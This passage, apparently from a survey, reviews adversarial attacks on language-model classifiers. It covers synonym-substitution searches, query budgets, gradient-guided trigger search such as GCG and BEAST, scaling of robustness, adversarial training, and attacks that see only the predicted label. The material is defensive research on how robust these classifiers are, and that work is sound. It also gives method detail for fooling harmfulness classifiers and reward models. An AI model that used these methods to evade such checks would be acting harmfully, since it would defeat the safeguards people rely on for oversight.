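Their random baseline visits the words in random order, draws one permitted substitute for each, and keeps it if the score improves. Two other baselines always take the closest or the farthest permitted substitute. A fourth, continued sampling, repeats the random procedure over the text until the label flips or it reaches a cap. They ran everything in the strict embedding space and again with all filters removed, so that any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours could replace it. These are some of the results for BERT on film reviews:

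| Method | With filters | Without filters | Words changed without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5% (5 queries) | 68.3% (12) | 51% |
| Farthest substitute | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27% |
| Continued sampling | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 38% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 99.8% (148) | 16% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 100% (2,504) | 9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% (2,456) | 100% (4,010) | 11% |

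Continued sampling matched deletion ranking with half as many queries in the filtered setting and about a ninth as many in the unfiltered one. Berger and colleagues explain the filtered result by the small number of substitutes, which means a careful choice can't be much better than a random one. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding has only 0.72 neighbours, and most words have none. If a 20-word review had typical words, five or six of them would be replaceable, and the review would have about a thousand altered versions before the other filters removed any.

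The original benchmark's results support this for short texts. In the same filtered space, Yoo and colleagues found that beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm each flipped exactly 21.8% of the film reviews, or 109 of 500. Three such different searches are unlikely to reach the same number unless each has found nearly every review that can be flipped within that space. Their agreement is better evidence of a ceiling than a single flattening curve. Random order (17.6%) even beat deletion ranking (17.0%), though by only three reviews.

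The unfiltered result is harder to interpret because continued sampling changed 38% of the words with no check that the new words preserved the meaning, so some of those reviews may really have changed sentiment. Continued sampling also has an advantage in both settings because it is allowed to change the same word more than once, which the benchmark forbids. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and treat continued sampling as an upper bound on what random sampling can achieve.

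The two papers mostly agree on the measurements they share. Both report 20.6% at 35 queries for greedy search on the filtered film reviews, but the genetic algorithm needed 516 queries in one paper and 2,659 in the other. They disagree about whether the choice of search method matters. Yoo and colleagues find a modest effect and a clear trade-off between success and speed, while Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the victim classifiers too easy to break for the comparison to be meaningful.

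But Berger and colleagues tested only two extremes, a space with hardly any options and one with no filters. The HowNet space lies between them, and there the success rate depends heavily on the search method. On the same film reviews, random order flipped 48.8%, deletion ranking 53.6%, greedy search 78.6% and particle swarm 82.4%. The claim that simple heuristics suffice is well supported for short texts with very few substitutes, but the older benchmark's results contradict it for richer spaces.

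Continued random sampling also seems to fail on long texts. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it against BERT on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews that run to a couple of hundred words. It lowered accuracy only from 90.9% to 62.8%, while the paper's own guided search lowered it to 11.7%. Random sampling used 125 queries per text and the guided search used 502, so a higher cap might have narrowed the gap. Still, random sampling succeeded far less often even though it changed more of the words (10.7%, against 4.2% for the guided search).

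### Searches designed to save queries

Some later attacks keep an existing search space and try to reach the same success rate with fewer queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reduces the queries needed to rank words by importance. A separate network, trained on a different dataset for a similar task, first estimates which words matter without querying the target classifier. For each word, the attack then groups altered versions of the text by meaning and queries one version per group. It combines the two estimates to rank the words, then makes the swaps as usual.

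This attack was compared with four older ones, each in the older attack's own search space. On BERT and Yelp, particle swarm succeeded on 93.2% of texts with an average of 73,307 queries, while the new attack succeeded on 91.6% with 554. In the PWWS search space, PWWS succeeded on 93.8% with 1,014 queries, and the new attack succeeded on 92.6% with 366.

The budget curves run from 0 to 2,500 queries on 500 test texts, all in the PWWS search space. At 1,000 queries, the new attack had flipped at least 200 more IMDB reviews and at least 100 more Yelp reviews than the best older method. Without a limit, PWWS had a slightly higher success rate against BERT on IMDB, at 97.5% compared with 96.4%. It needed an average of 1,584 queries there, so a limit of 1,000 cut off many attacks that would have succeeded. Reporting only the 1,000-query result would therefore make PWWS look weak, while reporting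 only the unlimited success rates would hide the advantage of ranking with fewer queries.

An ablation in the same paper partly supports the case for simple heuristics. When Maheshwary and colleagues replaced their ranking with a random order, success on IMDB fell only from 96.4% to 90.5%, and the average number of queries fell from 563 to 508. The share of words changed rose from 7.5% to 13.3%. In that search space, the ranking helped more with keeping the edits small than with making the attack succeed.

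BufferSearch saves queries at the next stage, when it tries substitutes. It keeps a record of how much each substitute tried in earlier texts lowered the victim's confidence. When the same word comes up again, it picks a reference substitute near the top 30% of that record and uses a statistical test to drop any substitute that isn't clearly better than the reference. On BERT and the short film reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 90.4% to 9.5% with 145 queries per text, and BufferSearch cut it to 10.5% with 86. Across all nine pairs of victim and dataset, BufferSearch used about a third fewer queries than TextFooler.

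Lv and colleagues tested limits from 30 to 750 queries on the short film reviews and from 100 to 2,500 on IMDB and Yelp. At low limits, BufferSearch flipped several times as many texts as TextFooler or PWWS, but at high limits the success rates of the three attacks converged. This would be expected of an attack that skips some permitted substitutes, because it reaches effective ones earlier but occasionally discards the only one that would have worked.

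Fixing the search space and the query limit doesn't fully equalise the conditions, because both attacks use information that the query count leaves out. Maheshwary and colleagues train an extra network, and BufferSearch learns from its attacks on other texts. An attacker with only one text to alter would have no earlier attacks to learn from.

The attack of Lee and colleagues raises doubts about whether higher success requires more queries. It uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores of all the texts tested so far, uses the model to choose promising untested texts to query, and refits it with the results. On BERT and Yelp, in the HowNet space, it matched particle swarm's 98.8% success rate with an average of 283 queries instead of 86,611. On short news texts in the WordNet space, it succeeded on 77.4% with 217 queries, while PWWS succeeded on 57.1% with 367.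 The trade-off that Yoo and colleagues observed therefore applies to the methods they tested, and a search that uses more of the information from each query can succeed more often with fewer queries.

Lee and colleagues also correct for a bias in average query counts. A method that flips only the easy texts will have a low average over its successes. On news texts that both their attack and PWWS flipped, their attack averaged 154 queries and PWWS averaged 311, a larger gap than in the overall averages.

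The method needs extra computation to fit its model, and the amount grows with the cube of the number of texts included. To limit this, the method splits long texts into blocks and fits the model to a subset of past queries. In a test against XLNet-large, a bigger network, the attack still took less clock time than PWWS to find adversarial texts.

Query counts from different papers shouldn't be plotted on one curve, even when the attack has the same name. For TextFooler against BERT on Yelp, Maheshwary and colleagues report 810 queries, Lv and colleagues 502, and Lee and colleagues 461, with success rates from 93.5% to about 99%. Each group fine-tuned or obtained its own BERT and set up the attack itself. The differences in their results are as large as many of the improvements that papers claim for new attacks.

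### Which limits are realistic?

If the best method depends on the budget, choosing one requires knowing which budgets are plausible. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for classifiers that detect unreliable content. The benchmark records the number of queries but sets no limit on them, on the grounds that some services restrict submissions severely and others hardly at all. An attacker who knows the victim classifier's training data could also train a copy and query it as often as needed.

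*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) sets limits meant to resemble those of a social media platform. Its attack uses a language model to rewrite the text, splits the rewrite into small changes, and applies them through beam search until the label flips.

For an outsider attacking a platform that strictly limits queries, only the results at the lowest query limits matter, and crude methods do comparatively well there. Developers testing their own classifiers can run many more queries and should do so, because an attack limited to a few queries would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

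### Newer victims

Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2020 design on current models, with several families of search methods, several fixed search spaces and results over a range of query limits. The closest study is *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* by Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025). In their main experiments, they replaced words with WordNet synonyms and varied only the method for selecting which words to replace. Using substitutes generated by BERT in a separate test brought no significant improvement. They attacked six models, ranging from DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to the language model Llama 3.

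Belde and colleagues started with a selection method that removes half the text at a time and continues with the half that matters more. This finds one important word quickly but needs more queries for each additional word. On IMDB, it used more queries in total than testing every word separately (547 against 430 for Llama 3), with the same 98% success rate. They therefore combined the two methods, splitting the text first and testing individual words once the pieces are small.

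The paper reports query savings of up to 25.8%. In its DistilBERT example, the sentence-based version took 362 queries, compared with 484 for the halving method. Testing every word separately took 425, so the saving over that method was about 15%. Against Llama 3 on IMDB, the sentence-based version took between 436 and 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 for testing every word. The ranking of the methods changed with the victim model even though the search space stayed the same.

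Llama 3 was no harder to fool than DistilBERT on IMDB, with attack success rates of 97% to 100% for both. But the attack could replace any number of words, and Belde and colleagues set no minimum similarity to the original text, measuring it only afterwards. The paper averages query counts over successful attacks, and its main results don't plot success rate against query limit, so it doesn't show the query limit at which one method would overtake another.

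Two 2026 papers study tight budgets on newer models, but only for attacks that see the predicted label without its probability. Liang and colleagues varied the limit from 50 to 500 queries, and their target models included a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) included LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o among its targets.

### From word edits to triggers

The attacks in all these benchmarks replace words in an existing text. A trigger search has fewer positions to fill but far more options for each. The 20-word review had 20 positions with four substitutes each, while a three-word trigger drawn freely from a vocabulary of 30,000 words has three positions with 30,000 options each, or 27 trillion possibilities. The totals are of similar size, but one round of greedy search would take 80 queries for the review and 90,000 for the trigger. If the trigger has to work on many texts and the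 program scores each candidate on ten of them, that round takes 900,000 queries.

Importance ranking, the best choice for long texts on a small budget, has no obvious equivalent in trigger search, because a new trigger contains no original words to rank. Methods that test every option at a position need a very large number of queries, which is why Wallace and colleagues used gradients to shortlist words. Methods that make a few random changes to a population of candidates don't have this problem. The genetic algorithm did badly at word substitution partly because greedy search needed so few queries there, and it might rank much higher in a search for triggers.

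## Experiments on search steps, compute and model size

An attacker who has the victim model's weights can skip most of the 900,000 queries in an exhaustive round of trigger search, because one gradient roughly estimates the effect of every swap at once. Researchers have used gradient-guided searches to measure how attack success grows with search steps and computation, and whether larger models are harder to attack.

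### Estimating every swap from one gradient

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called its embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$ of the trigger, and $\mathcal{L}$ the attacker's loss. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in $e_i$. Swapping in a token with embedding $e'$ therefore changes the loss by roughly

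$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e'-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

Wallace and colleagues took this first-order estimate from HotFlip, a 2018 attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts so that the estimate favours swaps that help the attack on many inputs.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token sits at $(1,0)$, and the gradient is $(0.5,-1)$. The loss is 2.5, so the victim assigns the attacker's class a probability of $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08. A candidate at $(0,1)$ would move the embedding by $(-1,1)$, so the estimated change in loss is $(-1)(0.5)+(1)(-1)=-1.5$. The table gives the same calculation for four invented candidates. Finding the values in the last column requires running the victim.

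| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(-1,1)$ | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| B | $(0,1)$ | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| C | $(1,0.5)$ | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| D | $(2,0)$ | +0.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

With a shortlist of $k=2$, the search runs the victim model on A and B and keeps B, which raises the probability of the attacker's class to 0.27. With $k=1$, it would have tested only A and reached 0.11. The estimate for A is poor because a gradient approximates the loss well only near the current token, and A is the farthest of the four candidates from that token.

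One forward and one backward pass per text give the gradients for every position in the trigger. The estimates for the whole vocabulary then require only multiplications. With 20 candidates for each of three positions and ten texts, exact re-scoring takes 600 queries, compared with 900,000 for the whole vocabulary.

### More candidates, a wider beam or a fresh start

Wallace and colleagues introduced the term "universal adversarial trigger" in 2019, while Behjati and colleagues were also working on universal attacks against text classifiers. The search used by Wallace and colleagues starts with a neutral word repeated to the desired length, then goes through the positions from left to right, re-scoring the $k$ best candidates at each one.

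The experiments tested three ways of using more computation. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved a five-word trigger against a sentiment classifier. Widening the beam helped little or not at all on classification, but it helped considerably on reading comprehension, where the model has to pick a phrase out of a paragraph. Restarting from different initial triggers also helped little, because the runs ended at similar losses.

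The worked example suggests that extra candidates helped so much because exact scoring corrects a ranking that the gradient often gets wrong. Wallace and colleagues concluded from the restarts that many effective triggers exist. Another possibility is that every run stopped at the same limit because they all used the same shortlist. Either way, bad starting points don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Limited hardware kept all these settings small (20 candidates and a beam of one in the main sentiment experiments), so the results don't show at what point adding candidates stops helping.

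Wallace and colleagues' most dramatic result required very little search. On SNLI, a single added word cut accuracy on the "entailment" pairs, in which one sentence follows from the other, from about 90% to under 1%. They also picked words, without gradients or queries, because they occur unusually often with the "contradiction" label in the dataset. Each of three such words cut one model's accuracy on the entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Some of the words the search found are negations, which can change the correct answer. A near-total success rate on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the search was good.

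### Three attacks with similar query counts

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both the attacker's compute and the size of the victim model. They turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples.

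All six classification tasks have two classes. Spam and IMDB use ordinary emails and film reviews. In Helpful and Harmless, the classifier compares two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the more helpful or the more harmless one. In PasswordMatch it decides whether two strings are equal, and in WordLength it decides which of two words is longer. Even the smallest Pythia classifier got at least 98% right on Spam and PasswordMatch, but no classifier reached 75% on Helpful or Harmless.

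The attacks append a suffix to the text, and they differ in how they choose it.

RandomToken draws ten tokens at random and tests them. If the label doesn't flip, it draws ten new ones without using the results of earlier tests.

**Greedy coordinate gradient** (GCG), a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, also uses ten tokens but improves them one at a time. Each iteration uses the gradient to shortlist 256 substitutes for every position, which makes 2,560 possible swaps. It then tests 128 of these at random and keeps the best.

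**BEAST** builds a 25-token suffix from left to right. At each step, it extends each of seven partial suffixes with seven alternative next tokens sampled from a small language model, then keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. It needs the victim model's scores but not its gradients.

For most comparisons of model size, Howe and colleagues ran 1,280 RandomToken draws, 10 GCG iterations or one full BEAST run. These attacks tested 1,280, 1,280 and about 1,225 suffixes respectively, so their query budgets were almost equal, although GCG also used gradients. On WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, however, GCG ran for only two iterations. Howe and colleagues chose the attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so a higher rate on one task than on another doesn't show which is easier to attack.

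GCG needs the victim model's weights, so its results apply directly to developers who test their own classifiers and to anyone attacking an open model. An outsider who sees only class probabilities could run BEAST, and one who sees only labels could run only RandomToken. All three attacks search separately for each text, so their curves show the search budget needed to flip the classification of one text and can't be used to predict the budget needed to find a universal trigger.

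### Compute as a share of pretraining

Howe and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $D$ tokens, a forward pass takes about $2ND$ FLOPs and a backward pass about $4ND$. Pretraining uses both, so it takes about $6ND$. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about $1.8\times10^{12}N$ FLOPs.

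One query on a 200-token text takes $400N$ operations. Pretraining compute is also proportional to $N$, so a query uses about $2\times10^{-10}$ of the pretraining total for every model in the family. If the program recomputes everything each time, a GCG iteration with 128 queries and one gradient uses about $3\times10^{-8}$ of that total, and 128 iterations use about $4\times10^{-6}$. A fixed number of iterations therefore uses the same share against the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers, although the largest requires about 1,500 times as much arithmetic.

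This unit works well for comparisons within the Pythia family but poorly for comparisons between families. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia. The same attack on a Pythia model of equal size would therefore use 60 times as large a share of training compute, even though the attack itself takes the same amount of compute. The share is also of little use to an attacker who pays per query.

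### What a slope means

Plots of success against computation flatten near 0% and 100%, which makes them hard to compare. Howe and colleagues therefore use the odds of success, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, and put both the odds and the attack compute $\kappa$ on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot has the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

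and solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho=\frac{10^b\kappa^a}{1+10^b\kappa^a}$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. The success rate $\rho$ grows roughly as $\kappa^a$ while success is rare, and the failure rate shrinks roughly as $\kappa^{-a}$ once failure is rare. Both attacks in the table start at a 1% success rate.

| Compute, relative to the start | Success with slope 0.5 | Success with slope 1 |
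|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99% |

Blind sampling also gives the values in the slope-1 column when the texts' difficulty follows a Beta distribution with $\alpha=1$. A guided search can produce the same line for other reasons, so one can't infer from the slope alone how difficulty varies.

A straight line also implies that enough compute would flip the classification of every text. Extending the fits beyond the range that Howe and colleagues tested therefore assumes that success has no ceiling below 100%.

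Within that range, success rose smoothly with compute for all the attacks and model sizes. The fitted slopes usually fell as the victim grew, so extra compute bought less against larger classifiers, but there were exceptions:

| Attack and victim family | Slope falls with size | No clear trend | Slope rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Pythia | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless | PasswordMatch, WordLength | – |
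| RandomToken on Pythia | IMDB, Spam, Helpful, Harmless, PasswordMatch | – | WordLength |
| BEAST on Pythia | Harmless | – | Spam |
| GCG on Qwen2.5 | Spam | Harmless | – |
| BEAST on Qwen2.5 | Harmless | – | Spam |

Larger models did better in 12 of the 18 combinations. For GCG on Qwen2.5 and Harmless, the curves look better for larger models but the linear fit indicates the opposite, so this combination can't safely be counted either way. The Spam results are the hardest to interpret, because in both families GCG had a lower slope against larger classifiers and BEAST had a higher one. The effect of classifier size on how much an attack gains from extra compute evidently depends on the attack.

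### Model size without a defence

The slope measures how fast attack success grows, but not the success rate at the start, which on IMDB was lower for the largest Pythia classifier than for the smallest. With 10 iterations, GCG flipped almost 100% of the reviews that the smallest had classified correctly, compared with under 20% for the largest.

This pattern doesn't hold reliably on the other tasks. On Spam, GCG succeeded more often against the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers seemed somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's training data, much of it written by larger models, made the small models about as robust as the large ones on Spam, the easier task.

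Some of this irregularity is probably due to chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an earlier account of the same project, describes fine-tuning classifiers from several checkpoints saved during the last 3% of Pythia's pretraining. Their robustness varied a lot, although the checkpoints were nearly the same model. Changing the checkpoint or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Each Pythia size was pretrained only once, so three fine-tuning runs per size can't average out variation from pretraining. A dip at one size is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size, though the very large gap on IMDB is harder to attribute to noise.

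The number of iterations is a more useful measure than total FLOPs for an attacker with a query limit. Larger Pythia classifiers consistently took more iterations to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took similar numbers. Total FLOPs always rose with classifier size.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means fine-tuning a classifier on texts altered by an attack, with their correct labels. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They increased the GCG attack from 8 to 64 iterations during training, because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in the later rounds. The defender therefore has to increase the search budget during training to keep finding errors.

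On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Large classifiers needed fewer rounds than small ones but more FLOPs. Any advantage in robustness they had at the start persisted but did not grow.

Adversarial training also lowered the success rate of attacks with a given budget. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of the victim's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against Pythia before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

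This protection carried over to BEAST at all sizes, but that was an easier test because BEAST was the weaker attack. Moving the adversarial tokens was a harder test. When the attack inserted them 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large classifiers kept most of their protection on Spam, and small ones improved more slowly. When it put them at the front, training on suffixes didn't reliably protect classifiers of any size.

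Training classifiers against RandomToken, a weak attack, gave conflicting results. In the 2024 account, it made them more robust to GCG only if they were large enough. In the later paper, small classifiers gained more robustness than large ones, and GCG's success rate against the small ones fell from above 95% to below 75%. The 2024 test ran GCG for 10 iterations, whereas the later paper's tests of adversarially trained classifiers ran it for up to 128, so the stronger attack may have removed the large models' apparent advantage. The training procedure and the range of model sizes also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the longer search alone.

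### When attacker and defender both double their compute

Howe and colleagues examined how much compute GCG needs to flip the classifier's labels on 2% of the texts after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the attack compute against the defence compute, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute doubles the compute the attack needs.

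For Pythia on Spam, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubled would have 41% more compute than needed, and the success rate would rise above 2%. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

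The individual points on these curves are rather uncertain because the target success rate is only 2%. Howe and colleagues evaluated 500 texts, so 2% is about ten successes, and the true rate could be roughly 1% to 4% from sampling error alone. They also had to interpolate between iterations to find where the curve crosses 2%.

They nevertheless suggest that defenders could win in the long run. In the Spam plot, attacking a larger model takes more compute for the same amount of defence, with both measured as shares of pretraining compute. If this trend continued as models grew, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending, even though each curve on its own favours the attacker.

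*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments using a preregistered method. It calculated how much defence compute each Pythia classifier needed before 128 iterations of GCG succeeded on at most 10% of the texts. On Spam, the requirement grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, the requirement fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest in the analysis. The exponents for the other three tasks were lower, at 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, although the interval for WordLength was too wide to support a firm conclusion.

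This supports part of the extrapolation. The compute GCG needs per iteration grows in proportion to $N$, so the compute for a 128-iteration attack grew faster than the compute for defending against it. But the number of iterations stayed fixed, and a determined attacker could run more.

Several other features of the data make a forecast risky. Howe and colleagues gave small models up to 60 rounds of training and large ones as few as 5, and strengthened the attack more slowly for the small ones. Canale thinks this probably inflated the estimates of how much compute the small models needed and made the exponent look too low. The estimated exponent was 0.25 among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. Weak evidence also suggested that the exponent rises with model size ($p=0.06$), and the largest classifier in the reanalysis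 had only 2.6 billion parameters. No classifier trained on RandomToken met the 10% target against GCG.

The defence also starts out using far more compute than the attack. In Howe and colleagues' Spam plot, the defence axis is labelled from about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ of pretraining compute, and the axis for attacking one text from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$. Suppose a defence uses $10^{-3}$ and an attack uses $10^{-7}$ per text, with a 2% chance of success. An attacker who needs just one error would have to try about 50 texts on average, using $5\times10^{-6}$ in total, or 1/200 of the defence's compute. But the defender spends that compute once to protect every text, so an attacker who wants to flip a million texts would need far more compute than the defender.

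The evidence suggests that adversarial training needs relatively less compute as Pythia classifiers grow, at least against an attack the defender already knows. It doesn't establish that larger models will eventually give the defender the advantage, particularly because training against suffix attacks failed at every model size when the attacker moved the tokens to the front of the input.

### Counting the steps to success

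*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* records how many steps each attack takes, because a success rate at a fixed budget doesn't show whether a text flipped on the second step or the last. The attacked models include retrievers, rerankers, which re-order the passages a retriever has found, and reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answer. An attack succeeds when an edited irrelevant passage ranks first, or when an edited bad answer scores higher than a good one.

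The search tests 256 edited texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 queries in all. Each edit is a simple string change such as swapping characters, a gradient-guided token swap based on HotFlip, or a replacement that a masked language model predicts from the surrounding text.

Against the undefended retriever, the gradient-guided search succeeded every time and took 16.2 steps on average. Training the retriever with a combination of defences did not lower the success rate, but it raised the average to 24.2 steps. This slowdown of about 50% would not be visible from success rates alone.

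The number of steps also helps explain why the study's smaller search, which stopped after 128 steps, exaggerated the benefit of adversarial training for a retriever. Strong training against simple string changes reduced the smaller search's success rate from 72% of passages to 9%, but reduced the full search's rate only from 99.7% to 78%. The training also raised the full search's average number of steps from 63 to 263, so for most passages it delayed success beyond the smaller search's limit without preventing it.

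The study enters every failed attack as 512 steps, so these averages depend on the failure rate as well as the length of successful attacks. For the undefended reward model, the gradient-guided search had a 95.3% success rate and an average of 93.8 steps. After training against such swaps, the figures were 68.3% and 258 steps. Without the failures, the averages are about 73 and 140 steps. The defence therefore roughly doubled the length of successful attacks, and much of the remaining increase came from failures entered at the cap. With a cap of 1,000, the second average would have been higher even if no further attack had succeeded. Leaving out the failures, however, makes the attacks look easier than they are because it drops the hardest texts. A curve showing the share of texts flipped by each step would avoid both problems.

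Model size had no consistent effect here either. Among three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust. In order of model size, the gradient-guided search succeeded on 86%, 68% and 88% of the bad answers, with averages of 230, 308 and 166 steps. With only one model of each size, this comparison can't separate the effect of size from chance differences in training.

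The benefit of using gradients varied just as much. Against the undefended retriever, gradient-guided swaps needed about a quarter as many steps as simple string changes (16 versus 63). Against the undefended reward model, they needed almost as many (94 versus 98). Using a masked language model's suggestions, which requires no access to the victim's weights, took only 49 steps against the same reward model.

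## Comparisons of label-only and probability feedback

Attackers without access to the victim model's weights see either the class probabilities or only the predicted class. The disadvantage of seeing only the class depends on whether they attack one text or many and on how large an edit they accept.

### What a failed candidate reveals

The 20-word review has four permitted substitutes per word, which gives 80 possible single swaps. Suppose that none of these flips the label, but one pair of swaps does. An attacker who sees only labels gets 80 identical answers and must then search 3,040 possible pairs, which takes about 1,500 more queries on average. An attacker who sees probabilities can keep the most helpful swap and test the 76 swaps that combine with it. If that swap belongs to the successful pair, the search needs at most 156 queries in total. If it doesn't, a greedy search may miss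 the pair.

To compare candidates, the program reduces each list of probabilities to one number, the objective. Write $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class and $p_t$ for that of the class the attacker wants. Three common objectives are:

- the true-class probability $p_y$, which the search tries to lower
- the cross-entropy $-\ln p_t$, which it also tries to lower
- the margin $p_t-\max_{c\neq t}p_c$, which it tries to raise.

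They can favour different candidates. In this invented example, the text is business news and the attacker wants the label "sport".

| Candidate | Business | Sport | World | Science | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.05 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.27 | −0.17 |

Candidate A ranks first by true-class probability, B by cross-entropy and C by margin. A already produces an error, so it is the best choice if any wrong label will do, but it is the furthest from "sport". B gives "sport" a higher probability than A or C does, but "business" still leads by 0.25. The gap between "sport" and the leading label is smallest for C.

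With only two classes, $p_y=1-p_t$ and the margin is $2p_t-1$, so all three objectives rank candidates for a single text identically. Their averages over several texts can still produce different rankings. Suppose one trigger gives the target class probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02 on two reviews, and another gives 0.20 on both. The first trigger flips one review and has the better average margin (−0.38 against −0.60). The second flips neither but has the better average cross-entropy (1.61 against 2.21), because cross-entropy penalises the 0.02 heavily.

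### Counting flips in a universal search

Label-only feedback loses less information when the attacker wants a universal trigger than when the attack targets a single text. If the program tests each trigger on 32 examples, the number of flipped labels can range from 0 to 32, so the program can rank a trigger that flips nine texts above one that flips six. This requires 32 queries per candidate, but a universal search would also need them with probability feedback.

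The count of flipped texts is least useful at the start of a search. If a random trigger has an independent 1% chance of flipping each of the 32 texts, about 28% of triggers flip at least one. If the chance is 0.1%, only about 3% do, and the other 97% all score zero, although an average margin would still rank them.

### How label-only attacks search

Most hard-label attacks on a single text first replace words with random synonyms until the label flips, which may leave a clumsy text, and then move back towards the original while keeping the flip. Starting from a flipped text makes the label more useful, because the program can measure similarity to the original without querying the victim and needs queries only to check that each new version still flips the label. For example, if the starting text changes eight words, the program can try restoring each one with eight queries in total.

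According to Liang and colleagues, TextHacker (2022) records which edits changed the label and uses that record to guide a local search. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses SSPAttack (2023) for comparison. SSPAttack restores as many original words as it can, then replaces the remaining changes with closer synonyms.

Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack instead starts from the original text. It holds a set of words fixed, randomly changes the others, and records how often the label stays the same. If the label almost never changes, the fixed set probably contains the words that matter, so the attack replaces those. This rate gives the attack a graded score from labels alone, but each estimate takes several queries. With a limit of 100 queries, PivotAttack changed the label of 47.5% of the short film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with between 36% and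 41% for seven other label-only attacks.

### LBA at low query limits

LBA, the 2026 attack of Guo and colleagues, starts from a heavily changed text but doesn't improve it greedily. It keeps returning to random positions among the words that the starting text changed and proposes a random synonym each time, so it can revise a poor early choice. Before spending a query, it computes an acceptance rate borrowed from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution:

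$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the current text, $x'$ is the proposal, and $g$ is a transition term based on similarity to the original. The function $\pi$ multiplies two scores. The first measures text quality, with half its weight on changing fewer words and the rest on meaning, grammar and fluency. The second increases with the number of times the position has appeared in label-flipping edits, so past labels partly substitute for the missing probabilities. LBA draws a random number and queries the victim only if $\alpha$ exceeds it.

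In an ablation on short film reviews, removing the record of past flips raised the share of words changed from 14.0% to 16.6%. It also reduced the share of accepted proposals that flipped the label from 29% to 22%.

Guo and colleagues set three query limits for each dataset, based on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs, and counted the queries used to create the starting text toward them. The table gives their results for BERT on 500 texts per dataset. TextFooler receives the classifier's probabilities, while the other attacks receive only its labels.

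| Dataset | Query limit | Success, label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best other label-only attack | TextFooler success (words changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
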